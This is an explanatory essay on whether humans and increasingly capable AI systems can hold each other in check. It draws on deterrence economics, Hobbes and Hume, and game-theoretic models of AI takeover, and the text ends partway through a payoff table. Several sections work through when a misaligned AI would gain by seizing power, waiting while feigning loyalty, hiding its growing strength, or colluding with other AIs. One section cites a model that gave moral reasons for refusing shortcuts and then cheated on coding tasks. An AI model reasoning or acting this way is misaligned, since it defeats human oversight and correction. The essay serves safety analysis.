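# Whether a balance of power between humans and AI systems can last as AI grows more capable

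## What it means for humans and AI systems to hold each other in check

A balance of power exists when no actor can impose its will on the rest, because the others could defeat the attempt or make it not worthwhile. The term is mostly used in the study of relations between states, but writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety now also apply it to the relationship between people and AI systems that plan and act on their own. People have power over these systems because they build them, own the computers that run them, and can retrain them or switch them off. That power may weaken as the systems grow more capable, and it may fail altogether with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Opinions on whether it would fail range from a flat yes to a fairly confident no, and much of the disagreement is over the old question of why anyone strong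 behaves well towards anyone weak.

### Incentives and values

Two clerks each mind a till in the same shop. Neither steals, one because the owner counts the cash every night and would catch him, and the other because he is honest. Both have clean accounts, and even ten more years of clean accounts wouldn't show which clerk is honest. Then the owner falls ill, and both clerks know that the counting has stopped. The clerk who was only afraid of being caught starts taking money.

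The clerk who feared the count behaved well because of incentives, meaning what other people would do if he didn't. The honest clerk behaved well because of his values, and that kind of good conduct continues even when nobody can do anything about a lapse. Most people act from a mixture of the two. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, the economist Gary Becker (1992) described running late to examine a student at Columbia University and weighing the likelihood and size of a parking ticket against the price of a parking lot. He parked illegally. He also granted that moral scruples keep many people from committing profitable crimes that nobody would detect. Police and jails exist because such scruples don't always prevail.

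The makers of an AI system are in the shop owner's position. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, could behave perfectly as long as people are watching and able to respond. Asking the AI for its reasons is a poor way to detect this. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 gave moral grounds for 88 of 100 refusals to take a shortcut in hypothetical dilemmas, and then cheated in 103 of 120 runs at coding tasks that no honest solution could pass.

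A check is anything outside an actor's own values that leaves the actor worse off if it abuses its power. Checks have three sources. The first is punishment, as when a shop owner sacks a clerk who steals or calls the police. The second is competition, because customers cheated by one shop can go to another. The third is the strong party's need for the weak. Even a clerk nobody can punish has a reason not to empty the till if doing so would close the shop that pays his wages. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a set of economic models to apply these three restraints to a misaligned superintelligence. In these models, possible sanctions on an AI include fines, caps on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and forfeit of a bond posted for good behaviour.

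Each source of restraint requires something different from the weaker side. To punish an AI, people must be able to hurt it. To make use of rivals, they only have to be able to leave. For the AI to need them, they only have to keep producing something it can use. In Thompson's models, people fare progressively worse as they fall back from punishment to rivals, and then to the AI's need for them.

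### When a penalty deters

Becker had worked out the logic of the parking ticket in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. A person commits an offence, on this account, if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the gain from the offence, f for the money equivalent of the punishment and p for the chance of conviction. The expected utility of offending is then

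p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk this shrinks to Y − pf. If the alternative is to gain nothing, the penalty deters whenever p × f is greater than Y: the chance of detection times the penalty has to exceed the gain.

Suppose the gain is 100 and the penalty 600. With a 20% chance of detection the expected penalty is 120, so the offence loses 20 on average and a calculating clerk leaves the till alone. With a 10% chance the expected penalty is 60, the offence makes 40, and he steals. The line falls at one chance in six. (Becker's offender keeps the gain even when convicted, so the 600 has to cover anything the court takes back.)

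In theory, a harsher penalty can make up for weaker detection. If breaking a rule gains someone 100, a penalty above 1,000 deters them when the chance of being caught is 10%, and a penalty above 10,000 does when it is 1%. Becker noted that, because catching people costs money, the cheapest policy against offenders indifferent to risk is to catch almost none of them and punish those few enormously. Real offenders seem to respond differently. In estimates he cited for seven felonies, the likelihood of conviction usually mattered more than the severity of the sentence. Penalties for AI also have a ceiling, because people can do no more than shut a system down completely, and how bad shutdown is for the AI depends on its goals.

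The same calculation can include the clerk's values. If his distaste for stealing is worth 60 to him, his net gain from theft drops from 100 to 40, and a 10% chance of detection, which wouldn't deter a clerk without that distaste, is now enough to stop him. If it is worth more than 100, the count is unnecessary. So even partly successful efforts to give an AI good values reduce the amount of checking that the rest of the world has to do. But a clerk whose distaste is worth less than 100 will still steal when there is no chance of detection.

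Greater AI capability can move every term, and not always in the bad direction. The figures below are illustrative.

| What changes | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 600 | 120 | 100 | Yes |
| The AI hides its conduct better | 10% | 600 | 60 | 100 | No |
| The AI can soften the penalty | 20% | 300 | 60 | 100 | No |
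| The AI can take far more | 20% | 600 | 120 | 1,000 | No |
| Gains triple, but AI auditors improve | 60% | 600 | 360 | 300 | Yes |

More capable AI could make misbehaviour harder or easier to detect. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) expect more capable agents to get better at disguising misbehaviour. But Becker cited fingerprinting, wiretapping and computers as technologies that made offenders cheaper to catch, and an AI auditor is a similar technology.

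Penalties become weaker if an AI can copy itself to computers that its owners don't control, or if people depend on it so heavily that switching it off hurts them more than the offence did. Thompson's basic model allows for the second case, because people lose something by imposing a sanction and may lose more than they did from the offence. However, a trusted system with a lot of work and computing power to lose would be easier to punish than one with nothing to lose.

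The gain is the most troubling term, because detection can't be more than certain and a penalty can't take more than everything the offender has. In the table's fourth row, even certain detection would fail, since the penalty of 600 is less than the gain of 1,000. A larger gain doesn't always mean a larger temptation, because Becker compares an offense with the best alternative, and lawful opportunities also grow with ability. But it does if the gain is control of everything and the AI's goals have no natural stopping point.

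Agarwal and colleagues study whether an overseer has reason to keep watching, using a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to inspect the answers. For the solver to behave well, the audit rate times the gap between the reward for good conduct and the reward after an audit exposes bad conduct must exceed the benefit of misbehaving. This is Becker's condition in different notation. Each inspection takes effort and benefits the auditor only if it finds something, so an auditor facing a well-behaved solver has little reason to inspect.

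Suppose misbehaviour is worth 1 to the solver and the reward gap is 5. The auditor gains 10 for each catch and loses 1 for each audit, with no fine for false alarms. Neither side can then gain by changing its behaviour when the auditor inspects 20% of answers and the solver behaves well 90% of the time. Doubling the gap to 10 makes the penalty harsher, but it only lowers the audit rate to 10%, and the solver still behaves well 90% of the time. By contrast, raising the auditor's reward to 20 for each catch increases good behaviour to 95%.

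Real systems don't settle reliably at such a point, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards continually during training. They report up to 52% fewer fabricated answers on programming problems from a small language model. They use "incentive" to mean only a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, so their result concerns how to give a system good habits. A balance of power depends on whether a finished system would hold back from an offence because it foresaw a sanction, which the result doesn't address.

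### When an AI would seek power

Deterrence only makes sense for something that weighs consequences. In a February 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith set out the conditions that must be met before an AI would seek power in ways its makers did not intend, which he calls going rogue. He groups them under agency, motivation and incentives.

Agency means that the AI searches through possible plans, including plans to seize power, that this planning drives its behaviour, and that it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out. Motivation means that it cares at least somewhat about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to benefit from hacking into extra computers. Carlsmith expects AI to meet these or similar conditions by default, because companies are trying to build systems that can run long projects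 towards real-world goals.

He is much less sure about incentives. For an AI to go rogue, its best rogue option has to beat its best non-rogue option. It isn't enough that power would be useful to the AI, because power is useful for nearly anything. His example is an employee who thinks she has an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company and getting away with it, though she would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money if it means living that way, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she wants to avoid getting caught.

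Invented values show how these interact. Suppose that keeping her job is worth 3 to her, life on the run with the money 8, and capture −10, and that her dislike of stealing takes off 1 whether or not she succeeds. At even odds, theft is worth 4 − 5 − 1 = −2, so she stays at her desk. At a 95% chance of success, it is worth 7.6 − 0.5 − 1 = 6.1, so she steals the money. She fears capture as much as before, but that fear now lowers the value of theft by only 0.5. She would stay only if her dislike of stealing took off more than 4.1, or if her job were worth more than 6.1.

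The three sources of outside restraint each affect a different part of this calculation. Punishment makes failure worse, rivals who would resist make success less likely, and needing the other side makes it more valuable to leave things as they are.

Carlsmith uses the framework to argue for working on an AI's options and its motivations together. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and nobody expects either to be enough alone. He observes that much writing on AI risk assumes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to defeat all others combined and dominate the world. An AI with many easy routes to control could disregard the risk of failure. It could probably also find a route that avoided the acts it was averse to. An aversion to lying, for example, would only lead it to take over without lying. Values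 that only forbid certain methods may therefore stop restraining an AI at about the same point that incentives do.

### Power over people and power to do things

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that when people reason that an AI gaining power means humans losing it, they usually switch between two meanings of "power". Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, while power to do things is the capacity to carry out a wide range of actions. When someone gains illegitimate power over a person, that person always loses power. But someone can gain power to do things without others losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and able to do a great deal, and the patients can do more as well.

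The standard argument that AI systems will seek power is that money, energy and computers are useful for almost any goal, so it concerns power to do things. The argument needs a further step to show that humans would lose out. An AI might want control over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering, or it might take resources that people need without controlling anyone. Bales argues that both become much more likely if the AI's goals stretch over long periods and large scales, so that more is always better.

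Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power, incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a decent life, such as food and shelter, and disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's say in where civilisation goes. These losses need not occur together. Bales imagines AI systems taking the rest of the Milky Way while people keep Earth, perhaps because people hold weapons destructive enough to make Earth not worth fighting for. Deterrence would have worked in that people could still live well, but they would have no influence over nearly everything that happened afterwards. Anyone who says that a balance "holds" should therefore specify which of these losses it prevents.

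Bales also questions how long an AI would have a reason to rule people. A weak AI couldn't do it, and one far more capable than people would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from their anger. Bales places domination in a "Goldilocks zone" between these levels of capability, and leaves open whether the zone exists. An AI beyond it could still be dangerous, because it could want the land and energy people live on even if it didn't need people. By then, its need for people would no longer restrain it, and the threat of punishment probably wouldn't either. Bales is sceptical that AI systems will take over, in the sense of gaining control that humans can no longer reverse, and he regards the arguments for the strongest assumptions behind takeover as speculative.

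### Three balances that are easy to confuse

"Balance of power" in discussions of AI can refer to any of three relationships, and evidence about one often gets used to settle another.

The balance between humans and AIs concerns whether people could make a grab for power by AI systems fail or not be worth attempting. The balance among AIs concerns whether any one system could overpower the others. The balance among humans who command AIs concerns governments, companies and armed factions whose AI systems follow their orders. A world with several AI systems, or several actors equipped with AI, of comparable strength is called multipolar.

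Having several powerful AI systems rather than one might protect people. Bales notes that people could ally with some AI systems against others, and that an AI facing such an alliance may prefer trade to force. But a balance of power among AI systems doesn't by itself give people any power. Carlsmith warns that AI systems people rely on to restrain one another might act together against human interests, or might each stop following human instructions without coordinating. Copies of a single model are especially likely to share goals, and systems from different companies may share flaws if the companies train them similarly.

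The balance of power among humans can collapse even if every AI system stays obedient. Bales sets aside, as a separate danger, a group of people using AI to seize power from everyone else. Making AI more obedient does not reduce that danger and may increase it, because a ruler whose AI systems carry out every order has less need of officials and soldiers who might refuse. Humans can also lose control of AI while the balance among them holds. For example, two rival governments might have AI forces so evenly matched that neither government dares attack, yet each might be unable to switch off its own forces.

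## The case that the balance fails once an AI can win a conflict

The bleakest view, which draws on an idea much older than AI, is that the balance between people and AI systems lasts only while people could win a fight or at least inflict serious losses. If that is right, an AI that behaves well while people still have that power does so because it is weak, however long the good behaviour lasts.

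### Equality of strength in Hobbes and Hume

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else. The weakest man can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. This rough equality doesn't bring peace by itself. Two men who want the same thing each have a reasonable hope of getting it, so they become enemies. Since neither trusts the other, each has a reason to strike first, a move Hobbes called "anticipation".

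But equality also gives both men a reason to make an agreement. Neither can count on winning the war that would otherwise continue, so each gives up his right to take whatever he likes, provided that others do the same. Hobbes wrote that promises bind people through fear of what will happen if they break them, not through words alone. Someone whom nobody could hurt would therefore have little reason to make such an agreement and no reason to keep it.

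A century later, David Hume considered a case of this kind in *Of Justice*, section three of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a rational species living among people but too weak in body and mind ever to resist them or make them feel its resentment. Hume thought the "laws of humanity" would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrict how people treated them. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever people wanted, and people would suffer no inconvenience from taking it. For Hume, the rules of property exist because they are useful in a society of rough equals who have to live with one another.

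If AI systems become the strong party and people the weak species, people's safety depends on the AI's values, which take the place of what Hume called humanity. Hume's real examples make that prospect look worse. He thought Europeans' superiority over the peoples they colonised had tempted them to imagine themselves as the strong party in his case, and that they had thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Kindness gave way when the weaker side had little else to rely on. Those peoples could fight back, and often did, so a false belief in one's own invincibility may be enough to end restraint.

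Hume's other example is more hopeful. He wrote that men, when united, had the physical strength to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" and win a share of men's rights. He credited women's charm for this. Whether or not he was right about the cause, the weaker group gained rights because the stronger group did not act together.

### One dominant system, or very many ordinary ones

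Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised his account of how a project might gain one. In past technology races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of that size matters little when progress is slow. But if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, the leader could complete that transition while the runner-up was still near the start of it.

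Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage. One reason is that it may be less averse to risk. A reader commenting on Grace's summary suggested that the United States government, when it alone had nuclear weapons, would probably have declined a gamble with even odds of dominating the world or being destroyed. An AI that was indifferent to risk and cared about resources on an astronomical scale might accept the same gamble.

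Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to the same page, thought a decisive lead was unlikely because new technologies usually spread. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Grace added that AI could be more capable than all of humanity without having such a lead, because its copies might be working for different owners.

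Those who expect superintelligence to bring dominance disagree over who would hold it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two such camps. One expects that the first state or company to build superintelligence will keep control of it and dominate its rivals. The other expects that the builders will lose control and the AI itself will dominate. A third camp expects AI to do much of people's work without giving anyone military supremacy.

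Many AI systems together might win a conflict even if no single one is dominant. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, argued on his blog Cold Takes that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity through numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assuming that human-level AI arrived around 2036, he calculated that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, perhaps until there were billions of copies.

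In Hobbes, the weak resist the strong by joining forces, but on Karnofsky's figures joining forces could favour the AI systems. He argued that spreading AI across many companies and governments would not protect civilisation if the AI systems had goals that conflicted with people's and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. He also expected a large population of AIs to find some way to avoid being switched off.

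The calculation supports only a claim about strength, because Karnofsky started from the premise that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. Several hundred million copies working for thousands of different owners, with people monitoring their messages to one another, would first have to organise into a single force. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, titled *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be problems of coordination between AIs, such as those at different companies. He still thought people would be in serious trouble if nearly all AIs were attempting a takeover, even for different reasons.

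Carlsmith treats the single dominant AI as the extreme case of what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which people remain in charge only because they succeed in restricting what AIs can do, or because AIs with a real chance of seizing power choose not to. He thinks people may well avoid the extreme case, since many slightly weaker AIs would already be guarding against the first superintelligence when it arrived. But people would then be relying on those weaker AIs to stay loyal, so he expects the broader condition to be much harder to avoid.

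### A model of the choice

An AI that could win a conflict doesn't necessarily gain by starting one. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, worked out when a self-interested AI would. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.)

The model divides time into equal periods, and the AI receives a reward r in each period that it operates. While people control the AI, they shut it down with probability p in each period, after which it receives nothing more. The AI can instead take over, which subtracts C from its payoff and uses up one period but permanently removes the risk of shutdown. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the AI gives the next period's reward relative to this period's, so an AI with γ near 1 is patient.

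An AI that cooperates gets r now. It will still be running next period with probability 1 − p, so next period's reward is worth γ(1 − p)r today, the one after that γ²(1 − p)²r, and so on. The whole stream adds up to

r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

An AI that takes over pays C, misses the current reward and then collects r in every later period, which is worth

−C + γr / (1 − γ)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and p is 0.01. Cooperation is then worth r / (1 − 0.9801), or 50.25r, and takeover is worth 99r − C. Takeover is worth more if C is below 48.75r, so the AI would give up nearly 49 periods of reward to remove a 1% risk of shutdown. The first three rows of the table use Saklakov's examples, and the last applies his formulas to a much smaller risk.

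| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Value of takeover before its cost | Takeover pays if its cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25r | 99r | 48.75r |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26r | 9r | 3.74r |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33r | 1r | Never pays |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 99.02r | 99r | Never pays |

Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI will almost always have an incentive to take over, drawing on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about AIs with randomly chosen goals. His formulas support a narrower conclusion, because in them an impatient AI never finds takeover worthwhile and a patient one ignores a small enough risk of being shut down. The patient AI does so because even a takeover that is certain to succeed and requires no other sacrifice uses up a period in which it could have earned r. In this model, a guarantee that people would never shut the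 AI down would remove its motive, but to provide it, people would have to give up their main power over the AI.

In the model, p is also the risk that an AI is shut down while it cooperates, so shutdown doesn't deter the way Becker's penalties do, by falling on offenders. If p rises from 1% to 10% with γ still at 0.99, the value of cooperating drops to 9.17r and the AI would give up as much as 89.8r to escape. So the more willing people become to switch off a well-behaved system, the more reason it has to rebel. Shutdown could deter a takeover only if it followed a failed attempt, and Saklakov assumes that attempts never fail.

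Saklakov also argues that if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, and both sides know this, trusting it is not a stable choice. People expect betrayal and try to shut the AI down first, and the AI expects that and fights, which is Hobbes's anticipation again. If the AI would lose by fighting, peace can last. But striking first only makes sense if people can still win, which is in some tension with the model's assumption that the AI is certain to succeed. People would also need to know the AI's incentives. Saklakov notes that checking them could be computationally intractable in the worst case, and that people might attack a peaceful AI they wrongly suspected.

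### When takeover can fail

A real attempt could go wrong. The extension below, which is not in Saklakov's paper, adds a chance of success q and supposes that an AI that fails gets nothing from then on. Takeover is now worth q × γr / (1 − γ) − C. It pays only if q is greater than

(value of cooperating + C) ÷ (value of winning)

With γ at 0.99, p at 0.01 and no cost, that is 50.25 ÷ 99, or about 0.51, so the AI needs slightly better than even odds.

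| Situation (γ = 0.99 throughout) | Value of cooperating | Value of winning | Cost | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of shutdown | 50.25r | 99r | 0 | 51% |
| 0.1% chance of shutdown | 90.99r | 99r | 0 | 92% |
| 10% chance of shutdown | 9.17r | 99r | 0 | 9% |
| 1% chance of shutdown, costly takeover | 50.25r | 99r | 20r | 71% |
| 0.1% chance of shutdown, costly takeover | 90.99r | 99r | 20r | Above 100% |
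| 1% chance of shutdown, victory brings ten times the reward | 50.25r | 990r | 0 | 5% |
| 0.1% chance of shutdown, victory brings ten times the reward | 90.99r | 990r | 0 | 9% |

The upper rows are fairly encouraging. If an AI has little to fear while it behaves well and would lose everything in a failed attempt, it needs very good odds before it tries. If the attempt itself would also harm it enough, it never tries.

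Most of this effect disappears in the last two rows. Saklakov's AI earns the same r before and after takeover, so it gains only safety. An AI that wants as many resources as possible would gain far more, and it would accept a low chance of success to get them. Treating it more leniently would then raise the chance it requires only from 5% to 9%. How much an AI wants from victory therefore matters at least as much as how often people switch AIs off.

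### Why an AI might wait

As AI systems become more capable, their probability of winning a conflict, q, may rise. Saklakov's model assumes that nothing changes with time, so the AI either takes over at once or never does. He acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's odds.

In the case with a 1% chance of shutdown and no cost, suppose the AI has a 60% chance of success now and will have a 95% chance in 20 periods. Taking over now is worth 0.6 × 99r, or 59.4r, which is more than the 50.25r from cooperating forever. Waiting 20 periods is worth 79.6r, made up of 16.6r in rewards collected along the way and 62.9r from the later attempt, after allowing for discounting and an 18% chance that people shut the AI down first. Even a small improvement can make waiting better, since an AI with a 60% chance now does better to wait one more period if its chance will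 be above 60.2% by then.

During those 20 periods the AI behaves as a loyal system would. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky compared the situation to a civil war, in which rebels mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to rise together and win. In the 80,000 Hours interview he went further and suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to do nothing at all, because if it were helpful and honest for long enough, people would put it in charge of more and more and improve its abilities themselves.

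Peace today is therefore weak evidence of peace later. Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be loyal or to be waiting for a chance to take over, and that a waiting AI would have a 10% chance of giving itself away each year. Five years without incident would raise the probability that the AI is loyal only from 50% to 63%. If a waiting AI would never give itself away, those years wouldn't raise the probability at all. Good behaviour is much stronger evidence of loyalty when the AI believed it could get away with something worse, but giving it a real chance to take over would be reckless. Staged opportunities are a safer test, but they work only if the AI can't tell that they are staged.

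Waiting is also risky for the AI. If the chance of shutdown is 10% per period, waiting 20 periods is worth only 17.6r, so an AI with a 60% chance of winning should try immediately. An AI that expects people to change its goals through retraining has a further reason to act early, because it can't count on its later self to pursue its present goals. The essay *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* considers the possibility that the first AI with goals and an understanding of its own situation won't be able to win quickly and reliably. Such an AI might still try if it expected to lose its chance.

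This leaves people with a tradeoff. Frequent shutdowns and replacements make rebellion more tempting, but they also make it happen earlier, when people are more likely to defeat it. Leniency makes rebellion less tempting, but it also lets a patient AI wait with little risk of being shut down. With a 0.1% chance of shutdown, waiting for a 95% chance of winning is worth 93.4r to the AI and lasting cooperation is worth 91.0r, so the AI would still gain slightly from treachery.

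### Patience, misjudgement and the value of cooperation

The argument applies only to an AI that is both misaligned and patient, and how patient an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 is depends on the length of a period. If a period is a day, the AI gives a reward one year away less than 3% of the weight of a reward today, and a 1% daily risk of shutdown makes shutdown within the year almost certain. If a period is a year, the AI gives substantial weight to rewards a century away. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that plan over an unlimited future, though companies want AI for jobs such as growing a business over five years. He adds that long-range concerns could arise by accident, for instance if an AI trained to avoid harm came to care about harm in the distant future.

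An AI also acts on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. Bayesian Investor's *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023), a blog post, gives a reason to think an AI that wrongly believes it can take over will come before one that can. Early systems should be good at tasks with plenty of feedback, such as manipulating public opinion. War is harder to learn because it depends on ideas about cause and effect that are hard to test in advance. This is conjecture, and an AI might equally underrate its chances. If the conjecture is right, the first takeover attempt could do terrible damage, but people would probably defeat it and understand the danger afterwards.

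Misjudgement on either side can also lead to a war that both would prefer to avoid. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies a standard model of war as failed bargaining. Suppose that people and AIs are contesting resources worth 100, that each side has an even chance of winning everything, and that each would lose 10 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Each side can then expect 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gave them more than 40. But if each believes that its own chance of winning is 70%, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides may analyse the same information differently.

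A shift in power can cause conflict even when the two sides agree about the odds. Suppose both know that the AIs' chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90%. After the rise, fighting would be worth 80 to the AIs and nothing to people, so the AIs could demand at least 80 in a settlement. People can expect 40 from fighting today and at most 20 from settling later. Unless the AIs can credibly promise not to use their future strength, people have a reason to attack now. The AIs also have a reason to hide how fast they are improving.

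Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human power. He compares a vastly stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who loses almost nothing in the conflict and has no reason to bargain. Hume reached a similar conclusion about creatures who can't make their resentment felt.

Saklakov's basic model leaves out any value the AI places on cooperation itself. He represents a fully aligned AI as one for which takeover carries a practically infinite penalty, but even a limited aversion to betrayal would raise the chance of success the AI needs before takeover is worthwhile. If betraying people were as bad for the AI as losing 40r, that threshold would rise from 51% to 91%. An aversion greater than 48.75r would keep the AI peaceful even if victory were certain. If victory multiplied its reward by ten, however, the aversion would have to be nearly 940r. Good values can therefore replace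 deterrence as people lose the ability to resist, but they must be strong in proportion to what the AI stands to gain.

The model also gives the AI only two options, obedience and takeover. It leaves out bargaining, trade and claims to legal rights, any of which might bring the AI more than r per period without a fight. If cooperation brought 1.5r per period with a 1% chance of shutdown, it would be worth 75.4r, and takeover would need a 76% chance of success to be the better choice. Cooperation would have to bring almost twice the original reward to match a victory that was certain and involved no losses, or nearly 20 times the original reward if victory multiplied it by ten.

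## The case that law and trade can keep the peace between unequal parties

Several writers think that people could live among stronger AI systems much as a frail old man lives among stronger neighbours. Any of them could take his house by force, but they leave it alone, partly because the police would come and partly because they are better off on a street where people's homes are secure. These writers think that who would win a fight matters less than whether both sides live under the same law and have something to trade.

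### Shared law in place of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made this case in 2009, after a workshop where most participants agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought law and trade mattered more. He argued that someone forced to emigrate would look for a country that wanted their skills, sold what they needed cheaply and protected them from theft and violence. They wouldn't choose by comparing the inhabitants' answers to a survey about values.

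Hanson compared robots that are about as capable as people to immigrants, and he would welcome able, law-abiding ones because they make the best partners. Once robots are far more capable, he thought, people are more like pensioners retiring abroad, who have few skills to sell and mostly need the locals to respect their property. He expected that if robots kept the peace with people through the same law they used among themselves, people's savings would buy them a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world. He concluded that creating and preserving good law matters more than getting robots to share human values.

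The comparison describes life under a legal system that already works. A pensioner abroad relies on courts and police that the locals maintain for their own reasons, and Hanson didn't explain why much stronger robots would keep treating people as owners. If they did so only out of respect for the law, with nobody able to make them, people would still be depending on the robots' values.

### Why robbing the weak might not pay

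Katja Grace at first thought Hanson's claim unlikely, but then found a reason to take it more seriously. On a simple calculation, an AI would take a person's property whenever the property was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the person would have produced with it. Grace objected that this describes one AI facing one person. In a society, law commits a very large group to siding with the victim, so even a strong robber faces everyone else.

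She gave two reasons why such a commitment might last without human kindness. First, robbers would have to win over a majority at about the same time. Anyone they approached might report them, and the plot would become easier to notice as it grew. Second, success would make the robbers less safe, because they would belong to a smaller group that had just shown it was willing to rob a minority, and any of them might be in the next one.

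An example shows how strong the second reason could be. Suppose people own 10% of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every AI becomes about 11% richer. But if the seizure also gives each AI a more than 10% chance of later losing everything in the same way, each is worse off on average. The break-even risk equals the share that people own. If people own 1%, a risk just above 1% makes the seizure a loss on average, so owning little may make Hanson's pensioners safer.

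Grace saw limits to this. An AI stronger than everyone else combined could ignore the law, and three AIs that together held most of the power could plot more easily than millions could. She was also unsure how much of the law's present stability comes from compassion and conformity, which AIs might lack. She warned against any obvious line dividing society in two. If everyone expects everyone else to join in robbing one clearly marked group, nobody has to plot in secret, and the robbery sets less of a precedent for robbing anyone else.

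In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AIs could respect one another's property while ignoring people's. They compare this to a farmer taking eggs from a hen, which doesn't lead his neighbours to conclude that he will rob them next. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could verify their honesty, and people could do neither.

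If they are right, both of Grace's reasons fail. AIs that can read one another's intentions have less to fear from informers, and an AI that can verify that its partners will rob only people has little reason to fear being robbed next. The break-even calculation then favors robbing people, because even a 1% share is worth taking when it adds no risk.

The comparison with a hen is imperfect because people, unlike hens, can own property and owe debts. People start out owning nearly everything, and AIs would get much of their property by buying it from them. An AI that declared people's titles void would therefore cast doubt on its own. But AIs could avoid this problem by agreeing to honour every title that an AI held on a certain date.

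### A game in which both sides attack

Legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, the philosopher whose bargaining model appeared above, rely more on trade than on outside enforcers. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider misaligned AIs of "moderate power", which might escape or defeat people but would take a real risk by trying.

Current law treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. If the AI shares only some of the company's aims, the company would do better to retrain or replace it, and courts and police would side with the company. The AI would then fail to achieve its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. The company benefits from the change, but the AI's retaliation could harm anyone.

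Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each player can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by stopping humans from pursuing their own goals, preferably for good. In each cell below, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans' payoff.

| | People attack | People ignore |
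|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

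The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters. They reflect the assumptions that a winner takes whatever survives, that fighting destroys a good deal, and that attacking is much better than being caught defending, which gives each side its reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the starting point. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

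Threatening the AIs with sanctions doesn't change the result. Becker's offender has something to lose, whereas these AIs already expect people to take everything.

### Why a right not to be harmed falls short

One alternative is to give AIs the kind of protection that animals have. The law could forbid companies to delete an AI or rewrite its goals without good reason, but still let them make it work nearly all the time. People's uncooperative move would then be to exploit the AIs, and the AIs' cooperative move would be to obey.

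| | People exploit | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

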